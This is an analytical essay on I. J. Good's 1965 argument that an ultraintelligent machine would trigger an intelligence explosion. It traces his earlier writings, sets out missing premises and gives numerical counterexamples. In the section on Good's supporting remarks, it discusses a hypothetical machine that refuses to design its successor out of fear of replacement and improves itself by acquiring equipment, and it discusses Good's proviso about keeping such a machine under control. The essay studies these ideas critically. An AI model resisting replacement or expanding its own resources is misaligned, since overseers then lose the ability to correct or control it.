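# I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion

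## What Good wrote in 1965

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about what would follow if people built a machine that outperformed every human at intellectual work. Such a machine could design machines better than itself, those machines could design better ones again, and machine intelligence would far exceed the human level. The British statistician Irving John Good, who published as I. J. Good, named the hypothesis and gave its best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The statement is three sentences long, in a long paper that is mostly about something else.

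### Good and the paper

Good (1916–2009) grew up in London, the son of a watchmaker and jeweller who had left Russian Poland. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went the same year to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Banks records in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) that he was the main statistician there in teams led by the computer scientist Alan Turing and later by two others. He also helped to design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic codebreaking computer, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. After the war he spent three years at Manchester University, which was building one of the first stored-program computers, and then eleven at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech in Blacksburg, where he lived for the rest of his life.

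Statisticians know Good as a pioneer of the Bayesian approach, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Cox (2013), in the biographical entry *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, writes that all of Good's work shares one theme, that people can reason clearly about many important practical and philosophical questions only in terms of probability. Good's use of words such as "probable" and "unquestionably" therefore deserves attention.

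Good based the 1965 paper on two talks. He gave the first in October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963, at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, toward the end of two years as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. The paper came out in volume 6 of the yearbook *Advances in Computers*. Virginia Tech's reprint of Good (1965) gives that volume's copyright date as 1965, but many catalogues list it under 1966.

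The paper is 58 pages long and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Most of the rest is about memory, meaning and the brain. Good expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he thought its designers would first need to understand the brain, or human thought, better than anyone then did. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a set of neurons that have come to fire together. In a twenty-page discussion, Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups of neurons that several assemblies can share, and used them to explain how a clue brings back a memory.

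Good's argument for the intelligence explosion takes up part of one paragraph near the start of section 2, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", which is four pages long. He did not return to it at any length. Good expected the machine to be very expensive and wanted to consider its value before discussing how to build it. He thought the value would be enormous, "although the sign is uncertain".

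### The passage, clause by clause

Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", where "man" means any human being. The machine must be much better than the best human at every intellectual activity. A computer that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, and neither does one that only equals the best scientists at everything they do. Good is stipulating what a term means, so the definition can't be false, though one can doubt that anything will ever meet it.

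Good makes his argument in the second sentence. He combines the definition with the factual premise that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", and infers that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". This inference is only about the machine's ability. In the next paragraph, he briefly discusses whether the machine would use it.

Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The inner quotation marks are his. He did not define the phrase, but the context makes its general sense clear. If a machine can design a better machine, and the better machine is also a better designer, the process can repeat, and Good expected the repetition to produce runaway growth. He did not say how much better each successor would be, how long each design step (one machine designing its successor) would take, or whether the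 growth would ever level off. He also did not state the premises needed to get from one better machine to a runaway series of them.

The sentence ends with the claim that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good presumably meant that the gap would keep widening with each generation of machines. Otherwise the clause would add little, since the first ultraintelligent machine is by definition already far ahead of human intelligence.

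In the third sentence, Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". People could go on inventing things, but they would no longer have to, because machines would do it better. Good made this conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often cut this condition, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

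Barrat also calls the passage a "simple and elegant proof". A proof needs true premises and a valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Someone can accept Good's definition, and accept that designing machines is intellectual work, and still ask whether an explosion has to follow.

Later writers usually call the process recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds, or turns itself into, a more capable one. "Recursive" means that the product of one round does the work of the next. The label came after Good and fits his main passage only loosely, since the machines there design other machines and none has to alter itself. The difference can matter because a machine may be able to rewrite its own program in an afternoon with the equipment it already has, whereas a newly designed machine still has to be built. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky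 quotes Good's paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and recasts the subject as "cognitive reinvestment", a financial metaphor for using intelligence to produce more intelligence.

### Earlier versions of the idea

At the end of the second sentence, Good cites three of his own earlier pieces, from 1951, 1959 and 1962, so he did not present the explosion as a new idea.

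The oldest is a book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, in which Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being a human's intellectual inferior to being their superior "if the machine could do its own programming". The remark already links superiority over humans to the ability to do the work of the machine's makers, but it doesn't describe a series of ever better machines or an explosion. It is closer to literal self-improvement than the 1965 passage is.

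Good came to the idea of an explosion through the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised to learn to tell visual patterns apart. IBM hired Good as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate it. He lectured on the subject at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958, and the company printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). Nearly all of it is about neurons, randomness in the brain and the faults of Rosenblatt's mathematics. On the last page before the references, Good considers what would happen once somebody had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could use it to design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology,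 and nobody would need to work any longer. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

The printed report shows that Good had the main elements of the intelligence explosion idea by mid-1959, and probably by the December 1958 lecture. Barrat places the idea's origin later, in the 1962 talks, and dates IBM's request to 1960.

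Good's 1965 argument is tighter than his 1959 version. He replaces "good enough" with a definition and explains that the machine could design its successor because design is an intellectual activity and the machine surpasses humans at all intellectual activities. He also now says explicitly that the explosion is one of intelligence. But he adds no support for the step to the explosion itself. He wrote in 1959 that it would "clearly" occur and in 1965 that it would "unquestionably" occur, and neither version gives a further premise for this claim.

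The 1959 report includes a remark about speed that the 1965 passage lacks. Good thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". In that case there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. "Critical size" was a familiar term in nuclear physics for the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, though Good did not spell out the comparison. His prediction assumes that machines stay nearly useless until they approach a threshold. If useful machines appear well before it, people get a longer warning. Good therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

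Elsewhere in the same lecture, Good came close to the idea of recursive self-improvement, though he did not use the term. He defined learning as modifying a procedure, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. A system's method of modifying its procedures is itself a procedure, which he called type II. A system that improves this method is learning to learn better, and Good added that there could be further levels above this one. He offered the scheme as an account of learning in brains and automata, and did not use it to support his argument for an intelligence explosion.

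The third piece is "The social implications of artificial intelligence", an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of half-worked-out ideas that Good edited in 1962. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good expects intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions. He thinks they will need to do so to make up for problems that their own existence has created, including unemployment caused by cheap robots and overpopulation after the elimination of disease.

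### How sure Good was

In the last section of the 1965 paper, under the heading "Conclusions", Good put a date on the machine. He warned that these conclusions were mainly his opinions, as they had to be in a paper on such a subject. His opinion was that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, since it would lead to an intelligence explosion. (The proviso about docility does not reappear here.)

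This is a much weaker commitment than "unquestionably", and the two fit together in a way that a little probability theory makes clear. Let M stand for the building of the machine before 2001 and E for the explosion. The probability that both happen is the probability of M multiplied by the probability of E given M:

P(M and E) = P(M) × P(E given M)

"Unquestionably" implies that the last factor is 1 or very close to it, and "more probable than not" implies that the product is above one half. Almost all of Good's doubt was therefore about P(M), the probability that someone would build the machine in time, rather than about what the machine would lead to.

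"Unquestionably" is a surprising word for a Bayesian to choose, because someone who gives a claim a probability of exactly 1 or 0 can never revise it, whatever the evidence. Good knew this. A friend told Barrat that late in life Good raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1 so that he could learn from new data. Perhaps he used "unquestionably" in its everyday sense. He gave no figure for the probability of an explosion, so readers have to judge the strength of his belief from that word.

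The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, and an earlier forecast of Good's had also failed. In the 1958 lecture he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, provided that it came within the next hundred years at all. That range ended in the late 1980s. These misses count against Good's judgement of how hard the machine would be to build, but not against his claim that it would cause an intelligence explosion, because that claim is only about what would happen if the machine existed.

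In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again cited an argument that an ultraintelligent machine would come within a few decades, and proposed starting an association to deal with its dangers. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence of the 1965 paper.

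## The argument, premise by premise

The first half of Good's second sentence rests on a sound piece of reasoning. Written out, it has three lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 because it applies a statement about every intellectual activity to one of them. Line 1 is Good's definition. Line 2 is a factual claim that he doesn't support, but it hardly needs support if "design" means only working out what to build. Building it takes factories as well as intellect. Good never wrote line 3 down, but the inference he marks with "since" depends on it.

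At this point in the argument, there is a machine that designs better than any person. Good then says that it "could design even better machines" and that there "would then unquestionably be" an explosion. To get from line 3 to the explosion, a reader has to supply six more steps. The table labels these steps with letters and inserts them among Good's numbered claims where the reasoning needs them. "Argued" marks a claim that Good derives from earlier ones, "asserted" marks a claim that he states without a reason, and "missing" marks a step that does not appear in the passage.

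| Step | Status in Good's passage |
|---|---|
| 1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity | Definition |
| 2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity | Asserted |
| 3. The machine far surpasses every human at designing machines | Argued (follows from 1 and 2) |
| (a) A better designer than any human can design a machine better than itself | Missing |
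| 4. The machine could design even better machines | Argued (follows from 3 once (a) is added) |
| (b) "Better" means better at designing machines | Missing |
| (c) The same holds at every later design step | Missing |
| (d) The gains add up to something very large | Missing |
| (e) The design steps come quickly | Missing |
| (f) The machine, or its owners, would carry the steps out | Missing |
| 5. There would be an intelligence explosion | Asserted |
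| 6. Human intelligence would be left far behind | True by definition once the machine exists |
| 7. People need never make another invention, if the machine is docile | Argued (does not depend on 5) |

### Better than what, and at what?

Good doesn't specify what his "even better machines" would be better than. If he meant better than the machines that people can design, line 4 follows from line 3 almost at once. But an explosion requires the machine to design something better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step. He argues that a machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Humans designed the first such machine, so that machine can design one more intelligent than itself.

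This step works if a designer's skill is measured by the best machine it can design. On that measure, a machine that surpasses all humans at design can improve on anything humans can design, including itself, since humans designed it. But people also call an engineer better for working faster, more cheaply, or with fewer mistakes. A machine that could produce in an afternoon the same design that took its makers ten years would far surpass them at designing machines, in an ordinary sense, but might still be unable to improve on that design.

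Good did not say which measure he had in mind. The stricter one makes step (a) true, at the price of making an ultraintelligent machine harder to build. Suppose engineers happened to build the best machine that anything could design. Nothing could then surpass them at design in the strict sense, so their machine would not count as ultraintelligent, however brilliant it was at everything else. The doubt has moved from the argument into the question of whether an ultraintelligent machine will ever exist. (A further complication is that many people together will have designed the first machine, while Good's definition compares it with one person at a time.)

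A successor could also outdo its predecessor at physics, chess and drug discovery but be no better at designing machines, in which case the process would stall after one round. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that arguments for runaway growth often confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's own intelligence at it. He noted that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and that neural networks had become far better at recognising speech and objects without improving deep learning, the method that produced them.

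That last remark is now out of date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which models the growth that Good described, the philosopher Toby Ord gives several examples of AI contributing to its own development, including systems that found better methods for training neural networks and systems that helped write the code for new AI models. Walsh's distinction doesn't depend on his example, though. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving the system that does it, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the other.

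Good could answer by taking "better" as broadly as "surpass" in his definition, so that a better machine beats its predecessor at every intellectual activity, including design. Step (b) would then follow by the same inference that gave line 3. But step (a) would become much harder, because the first machine would have to design something superior to itself in every respect, and it is less obvious that it could. The argument has to use the same sense of "better" throughout, and although a looser sense makes line 4 easy to believe, the process may then go no further.

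### From one design step to many

Good never states that the process repeats. Ord calls the idea "implicit" in the passage, which seems right because a single improved machine would not be an explosion. Elsewhere in the paper, Good says ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones, so he clearly had a series in mind.

Chalmers's reasoning for the first design step also applies to the second. If the first machine designed the second, and the second is a better designer than the first, then the second can design something better than itself. But each repetition requires the newest machine to be a better designer than its maker, and Good's definition cannot guarantee this because it only compares machines with people. The thousandth machine could meet the definition by far surpassing every human, even if it were only slightly better than the nine hundred and ninety-ninth, or no better.

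The returns to intelligence are the further improvement in machine intelligence that a given gain in the designer's intelligence yields. Good's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that these returns stay high enough, for enough design steps, to produce an explosion. Without this assumption, the returns premise, the argument is invalid because Good's stated premises could be true and his conclusion false.

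Suppose that the best human scores 100 at every intellectual activity and the first machine scores 200. The first machine designs one that scores 250. That machine designs one that scores 275, and the next scores 287.5. Each gain is half the one before, so after n design steps the score is

300 − 100/2ⁿ

The tenth successor scores 299.9, and no machine ever reaches 300. Yet all of Good's stated premises are true. The first machine scores twice as high as the best human at everything, including machine design, and it can design a machine better than itself. Even steps (a), (b) and (c) hold, since every machine in the series can design a better one than its maker could. The improvements continue forever, but their total always stays smaller than the gap between the best human and the first machine.

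Walsh gives the same counterexample: if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Chalmers considers a version with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which compound to about 21% even if they continue forever.

Yampolskiy (2017) makes this mistake in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh. He describes Chalmers as having shown that if one system can produce a slightly more capable one, generalising the process leads to superintelligence after enough generations. In the counterexample, each system produces a slightly more capable one, but the series never reaches superintelligence. Chalmers requires each machine to beat its designer by at least a fixed margin, which is a much stronger condition.

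Shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as Ord shows using series of this kind. If the gains were 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on, each being 50 divided by the number of the design step, the score would eventually pass any figure. But it would take about five million design steps to reach a score of 1,000. An explosion therefore also requires the total gain to become large within a number of steps that somebody could actually carry out.

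### How long the steps take

Now suppose that the gains do become large. Every machine scores twice as high as its designer, but each design step takes twice as long as the one before: one year, then two, then four, then eight. A machine more complicated than its predecessor might well take longer to design and test, even for a more capable designer. The results would look like this:

| Years since the first machine | Score of the newest machine |
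|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 |
| 7 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 3,200 |

The score rises by an average of 200 points a year during each step, so its growth is linear. Ten design steps take 1,023 years and produce a successor that scores 204,800. If each step had taken one year, the tenth successor would have reached the same score after ten years.

Whether this case refutes Good depends on what he meant by an explosion, because he didn't say how fast it had to be. Later writers tend to include speed in the definition. Chalmers, in a 2012 reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, defines an intelligence explosion as a "rapid increase" to far more than human intelligence. Under that definition, Good's premises are true in the example and his conclusion is false. A defender could say that an explosion only has to end in enormously intelligent machines, however long that takes, but hardly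 anyone uses the word that way.

Good's 1959 remark about a very short transition concerns the arrival of the first good machine and gives no reason to think that later design steps would be short.

Ord shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which intelligence passes every finite level before some fixed date, has separate requirements for size and time. When improvement comes in discrete steps, the total gain must have no upper limit, and the steps must shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Good did not claim anything this strong, and real machines would reach some limit first. Still, the halving gains in the first example fail the size requirement, and the lengthening steps in the second fail the time requirement.

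### The trouble with scores

Both examples assume that intelligence can be measured in points, which raises the question of what the points measure. The issue arises in a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which objects to Good's "unquestionably" by comparing machine design with chess. For more than thirty years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, while their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose roughly linearly. If designing machines is like that, huge increases in a designer's intelligence produce only modest increases in its output, and machine intelligence grows barely faster than linearly.

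However, Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that a steady rise in Elo, like the one over these thirty years, means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The chess record is therefore weaker evidence for slow growth than the straight line suggests.

The score that stops short of 300 can be rescaled in the same way. Dividing 10,000 by each score's distance below 300 gives the best human 50, the first machine 100, and its successors 200, 400 and 800. The machines are the same, but each now scores twice as high as the last. This rescaling is less artificial than it looks. Ord compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with the average time it works between failures. As accuracy approaches 100%, the gains in percentage points shrink toward zero while the time between failures grows without limit.

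So whether a series of machines counts as an explosion can depend on the scale. Chalmers accepts this, and asks only for a scale that fits people's intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough to make the conclusion interesting. Good specified no scale, and his premises need none, because "surpass" and "better" only rank machines and people. The only word he uses for amount is "far", which describes the gap between the first machine and humans. A ranking of later machines doesn't show how far apart they are or how long each took to design. Someone who prefers the rescaled scores can describe the first example as an explosion, but has to introduce and defend that scale, because Good's premises do not supply it.

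### From "could" to "would"

The missing steps so far concern what machines are able to do, and how fast. Good's sentence also moves from what the machine "could" do to what "would" happen. But an explosion requires the machines to use their ability repeatedly, and every design step takes willingness, money and materials. Good (1959) had already made the same inference.

Chalmers states the assumption explicitly when he says he expects ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". He calls anything that prevents this, such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed, a "defeater". He thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is a lack of motivation, or a motive to prevent the next step.

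Good's proviso about control makes the gap more pressing. The next design step depends on what people want if they keep control of the machine, and on the machine's goals if they don't. Good briefly considered a machine that refuses to design its successor, but not one whose owner forbids it to. Ord mentions compulsory pauses and limits on monthly increases in capability among the possible responses to recursive self-improvement. A strict enough pause would prevent an explosion even if the machines had every ability that Good attributed to them.

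However, one willing owner with the necessary equipment might be enough for an explosion, as might one machine built to value creating better machines. Chalmers allows that an explosion might be inevitable if the first machine had that value, but adds that other machines could hold back one that came later. Step (f) is therefore partly a claim about politics and competition, so the machine's superior intelligence doesn't settle whether it is true.

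### What is left to prove

The clause about human intelligence being "left far behind" is true of the first ultraintelligent machine by definition, whether or not an explosion follows. The gap could also keep widening without an explosion. In the example with halving gains, the gap between the best human and the newest machine grows from 100 points to almost 200 while machine intelligence levels off.

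Good's remark about the last invention also does not depend on the explosion, although he derives it from the explosion in his conclusions. If the first ultraintelligent machine is docile and willing to work, people need not invent anything again, even if it never designs a successor.

The explosion is therefore the only part of Good's conclusion that still needs proof. A reader who finds it obvious that such a machine would leave humans behind may feel that the explosion is obvious too. Walsh, however, predicted in a 2016 paper that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and argued in it that runaway growth in their intelligence was improbable.

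### Proof or plausibility argument

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, come close to calling belief in the explosion groundless. They hold that belief in something momentous and unseen can rest on deductive argument, direct perception or faith. They find that the arguments for the singularity fail and that observation counts against it, so only faith remains. As an example of such observation, they noted that a bright toddler used natural language far better than any computer. That was fair in 2011 but is now plainly false. They were also discussing whether the singularity would come within about a century, whereas Good's claim is about what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed.

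Their scheme also leaves little room for an argument that makes its conclusion probable without proving it, which is the most charitable way to read Good's. He was writing partly for engineers and needed to give them a quick reason to think such a machine would be worth its cost. In the introduction he says that the early stages of any project need the most speculation, and he doesn't apologize for his own. Later in the paper he counts himself among those who define reasoning as "logic plus probability". By that standard, an argument can be good even if its premises don't guarantee its conclusion.

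On this reading, Good leaves engineers to fill in steps that they would probably find natural. A better designer usually produces better designs, and people who have a profitable machine usually want a better one. The two numerical examples then describe ways the explosion could fail to happen, rather than refute the argument. What matters is how likely those failures are, and judging that requires evidence about the returns to intelligence, the length of design steps and the people in charge, none of which Good could get from his definition.

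Even on the charitable reading, Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. If the explosion needs all six missing steps, it can be no more probable than all six holding together. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 90% probability given the ones before it. The probability that all six hold is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 99% each, it is about 94%. Someone who found every step very plausible could reasonably expect an explosion and still be far from certain of it.

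## What Good offered in support

Good states the argument in three sentences. In the rest of section 2 of his paper, he answers two objections, puts a price on the machine and begins to describe how people might build it. Later writers seldom quote these paragraphs. Yudkowsky, for example, reproduces the famous passage without them. Some of the remarks make a missing step in the argument easier to believe, while others make one harder to believe.

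### The machine that refuses to design its replacement

Good first considers whether a machine would be willing to design a better one. He recalls a science-fiction story, which he does not name, in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. If every ultraintelligent machine refused, there would be no series of machines designing better machines, however capable they were. Good thinks this difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment".

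This helps with step (f), the assumption that the machine or its owners would carry out the design steps. A selfish machine has a reason not to design a rival, but it also has a reason to add to its own abilities. The reply deals with only one motive for refusing, though. A machine might have no wish to improve, and Good again mentions only what it could do. Even the selfish machine might hesitate, because Good expected it to improve "out of all recognition", and a machine that fears replacement may not find that much better than being replaced. It would have some grounds for that fear, since two paragraphs later Good lists among the ethical problems whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it is obsolete.

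This is the only place in the paper where Good describes an ultraintelligent machine redesigning itself, and the improvement comes from hardware. The machine in his example obtains more equipment, which somebody has to make, pay for and connect. It does not rewrite its program. Good's only word in these paragraphs for the pace of improvement after the first machine is "gradually", which suggests something slower than an explosion. So the reply gives some support to step (f) but none to step (e), the claim that the design steps come quickly.

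### Bowden's objection and "double the cost"

In August 1962 the British physicist B. V. Bowden argued on television that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because human brains are easier to produce "by the usual method". Good had come across a similar point at a meeting of engineers. He thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

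Good mostly accepted Bowden's point about cost, agreeing that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical. But such a machine would also fall short of Good's definition of ultraintelligence, so it could not start the explosion he had described. To get from Bowden's machine to an ultraintelligent one, Good offered an estimate. He thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build the ordinary machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

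Good gives only one figure for how fast machine intelligence would rise above the human level. According to him, a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person who ever lived at every intellectual activity would cost twice as much as a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person. Going from ordinary intelligence to far beyond genius would therefore cost no more than reaching ordinary intelligence in the first place. If that is right, the human level is not a natural stopping place, because anyone who reached it could go well past it by spending the same amount again.

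Good gives a partial reason for the estimate only later, when he discusses how children learn language. He thinks a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and speech sounds is more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If so, he says, most of the struggle in building an ultraintelligent machine will be to build one with the intelligence of an ape. Going from there to the intelligence of an ordinary person, and then of a genius, would then take fairly little work by comparison.

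The two estimates conflict if "struggle" and "cost" measure the same thing. Most of 2C is more than C, so an ape-level machine would cost more than a human-level machine, which costs only C. The estimates are compatible if "struggle" means the difficulty of the research and "cost" means the price of the finished machine. Good may also have meant the doubling as a generous upper limit.

Another of his figures shows that doubling the hardware would not be enough by itself. Good cites an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and adds, presumably as a joke, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If whales are not ultraintelligent, having three times as many neurons does not guarantee ultraintelligence, and the second C would have to be spent on something besides a larger network.

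Even if the estimate is correct, it gives the returns premise almost no support, because it is about returns to money. The premise is about what happens when the designer becomes more intelligent. People design both the ordinary machine and the one that costs twice as much, so comparing the two can't show this. The estimate also covers only the interval just above the human level. It would be consistent with Good's estimate whether a 4C machine surpassed the 2C machine by as much as the 2C machine surpasses an ordinary person or was only slightly better.

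Good is also much less confident here than in the famous passage. He says there that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he calls the double-cost estimate only "fairly probable". The two claims are compatible, since the estimate concerns only the machine's cost. However, the interval just above human ability is the easiest for people to judge, and Good is unsure even about that. He gives no estimate for the later intervals, on which the explosion depends.

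### What the machine would be worth

Good next asked whether the expense would be justified, and he measured it in a unit of his own. C. F. Carter had estimated that his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good treated this sum as one keynes, so a millikeynes is £100 million and a megakeynes, or a million keynes, is £10¹⁷.

Good says that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more than Keynes, since it far surpasses every human intellect, including Keynes's. That holds only if the machine is used well, which is why he adds that the sign of the value is uncertain. He then suggests that a megakeynes might not be an extravagant figure, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. The sum is far greater than all the wealth in the world, so it makes sense only as a price on something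 that people cannot buy.

Good's estimate of the money available was far lower. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, a billionth of a megakeynes, and thought that even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!" At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, a millikeynes was $280 million, the same order of magnitude as the $100 million he had mentioned in 1959.

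Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, might cost $100 billion, or about 360 times a millikeynes, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. If the double-cost estimate applies to this machine, an ultraintelligent one would cost $200 billion, or more than 700 times a millikeynes. At ten dollars per neuron, the money he thought obtainable would buy 28 million artificial neurons, while he put the number in the human cerebral cortex at about five billion. His first machine therefore needed much cheaper parts, or a much more economical design than the brain's.

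The valuation also bears on step (f), because somebody has to pay for each design step. The machine's value gives people a reason to pay, but that may not be enough. Good estimated that the machine could be worth a billion times more than its sponsors would spend on it. One explanation is that a single government or company would have to pay for something that benefits the whole human race.

Good expected demonstrations to attract funding. He thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and computers working closely together might perform the best intellectual feats, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He gave chess as an example. He predicted that such feats would probably encourage large grants for further work by about 1980. The same reasoning applies to the later design steps, since investors who have seen one ultraintelligent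 machine will find it easier to believe in the next.

But the later machines might also cost more. Suppose the first costs a millikeynes and each successor costs twice as much as the one before. The tenth successor would cost 1,024 millikeynes, or about £102 billion. That would still be a bargain if the machine were worth anything like a megakeynes, but someone would have to fund it. More intelligent designers might find cheaper designs, but Good does not estimate how much they could save.

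### How the first machine would be built and taught

Good described the first ultraintelligent machine in some detail, though he said he would offer no blueprint. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but the brain has an enormous number of parts working at the same time, and computers had nothing comparable. He therefore assumed that the machine would be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at once, though he was not entirely certain it needed to be. It would consist largely of an artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system attached. The computer and retrieval system would cost millions of dollars but add little to the machine's total cost.

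One of Good's suggestions was to connect the network's artificial neurons by radio instead of wires. Each neuron might contain a tiny transmitter and receiver with a very short range. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger.

The machine would then learn as a child does. When it did well, a reward would tend to strengthen the connections that had contributed, and unused connections would tend to weaken. Good wanted each change to be small and have a low probability, because otherwise the connections would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. A human would do much of the teaching, so Good thought the machine should be something of a robot, perhaps with sight, touch and artificial limbs, so that the teacher could easily understand what it was sensing and doing. It would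 also need ordinary language so that the teacher could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the teacher.

Good could have used the speed of electronics to argue that design steps would be fast, but he did not. If electronic parts are a million times faster than neurons, a machine might think through a design much faster than a person could. And if the first machine taught the second, the lessons would not have to go at a human pace. Good mentioned the speed of electronic pulses only to compare computers with the brain and to argue that the machine would need to be highly parallel.

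### Thought, trials and equipment

Good's account of how to build the machine complicates the second line of his argument, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. He did not think anyone could work out the design by thought alone. The designers would have to use successive approximation, through "speculation, theory, and experiment", to find the right parameters, such as the number of connections and how strongly neurons inhibit one another, and even the right general approach.

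Experiments with large artificial neural networks are expensive. Good wanted to know whether a thin sheet of neurons like the cortex could hold a very large number of distinct cell assemblies, the groups of neurons that stand for thoughts in his theory. If mathematics could not settle this, he suggested testing an artificial network of about 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 neurons. At his price of ten dollars per neuron, the five billion neurons would cost $50 billion, though he added that people would naturally try smaller experiments first. Such experiments may also be slow. If a network has to learn like a child, its designer can tell little about its final abilities until somebody has taught it, and so may have to wait through much of its education to find out whether the parameters were right.

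An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than people at speculation and theory, and it would choose its experiments better. But it would still need equipment to run them, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee that it has any. His premises establish that the machine is a superior thinker, but by his own account thinking is only part of designing one.

Good does suggest ways thought could save money. He warns that without advances in theory "the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive", which implies that better theory would reduce the number of trials. He also says that designers can make up for a lack of ingenuity with money and complication. For example, a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be able to learn to be ultraintelligent, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with 10¹³, which is 10,000 times as many.

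Ingenuity makes a large difference between the careless machine and the good one, and this is the paper's best support for the idea that a better designer gets much better results. How far it supports an explosion depends on how good human designers already are. If they would produce something like the careless machine, an ultraintelligent designer has a great deal of room for improvement, but if they would produce something like the good one, most of the saving has been made before the first ultraintelligent machine starts work. Good meant the figures as an illustration, and he doesn't say where human designers fall on this scale or how far below 10⁹ the number could go.

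Another example is the design of a "canonical language" for representing meaning in a machine, in which every statement could be reduced to a single standard form. Good thought this would be extremely difficult and might take an ultraintelligent machine. The example gives some support to step (a), that a better designer than any human can design something better than itself, because the first machine might find a way to handle meaning that its makers could not. But Good also allowed that such a language might be logically impossible, in which case no machine could design it.

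Good thought a machine might outdo the brain by keeping a longer train of thought in mind at once. But he also thought that "for a given cost in equipment" the useful length must have a limit, because beyond a certain level of complexity the network would be too small to handle the relations between its concepts. To go further, the machine would need a larger network. This may be why the reluctant machine in his example improves itself by acquiring new equipment.

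Good might have replied that all this concerns only the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. They might find designs that need few experiments, little hardware and no period of teaching, or they might find that each new design needs more testing than the last. How far thought can replace trials and equipment is a factual question, which researchers now study by measuring how much AI research depends on computing power. If thought can replace nearly all of them, a more intelligent designer could speed up the whole process. Otherwise, even a machine that calculates very quickly may have to wait for somebody to build and teach the next test network.

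## When returns to intelligence produce an explosion

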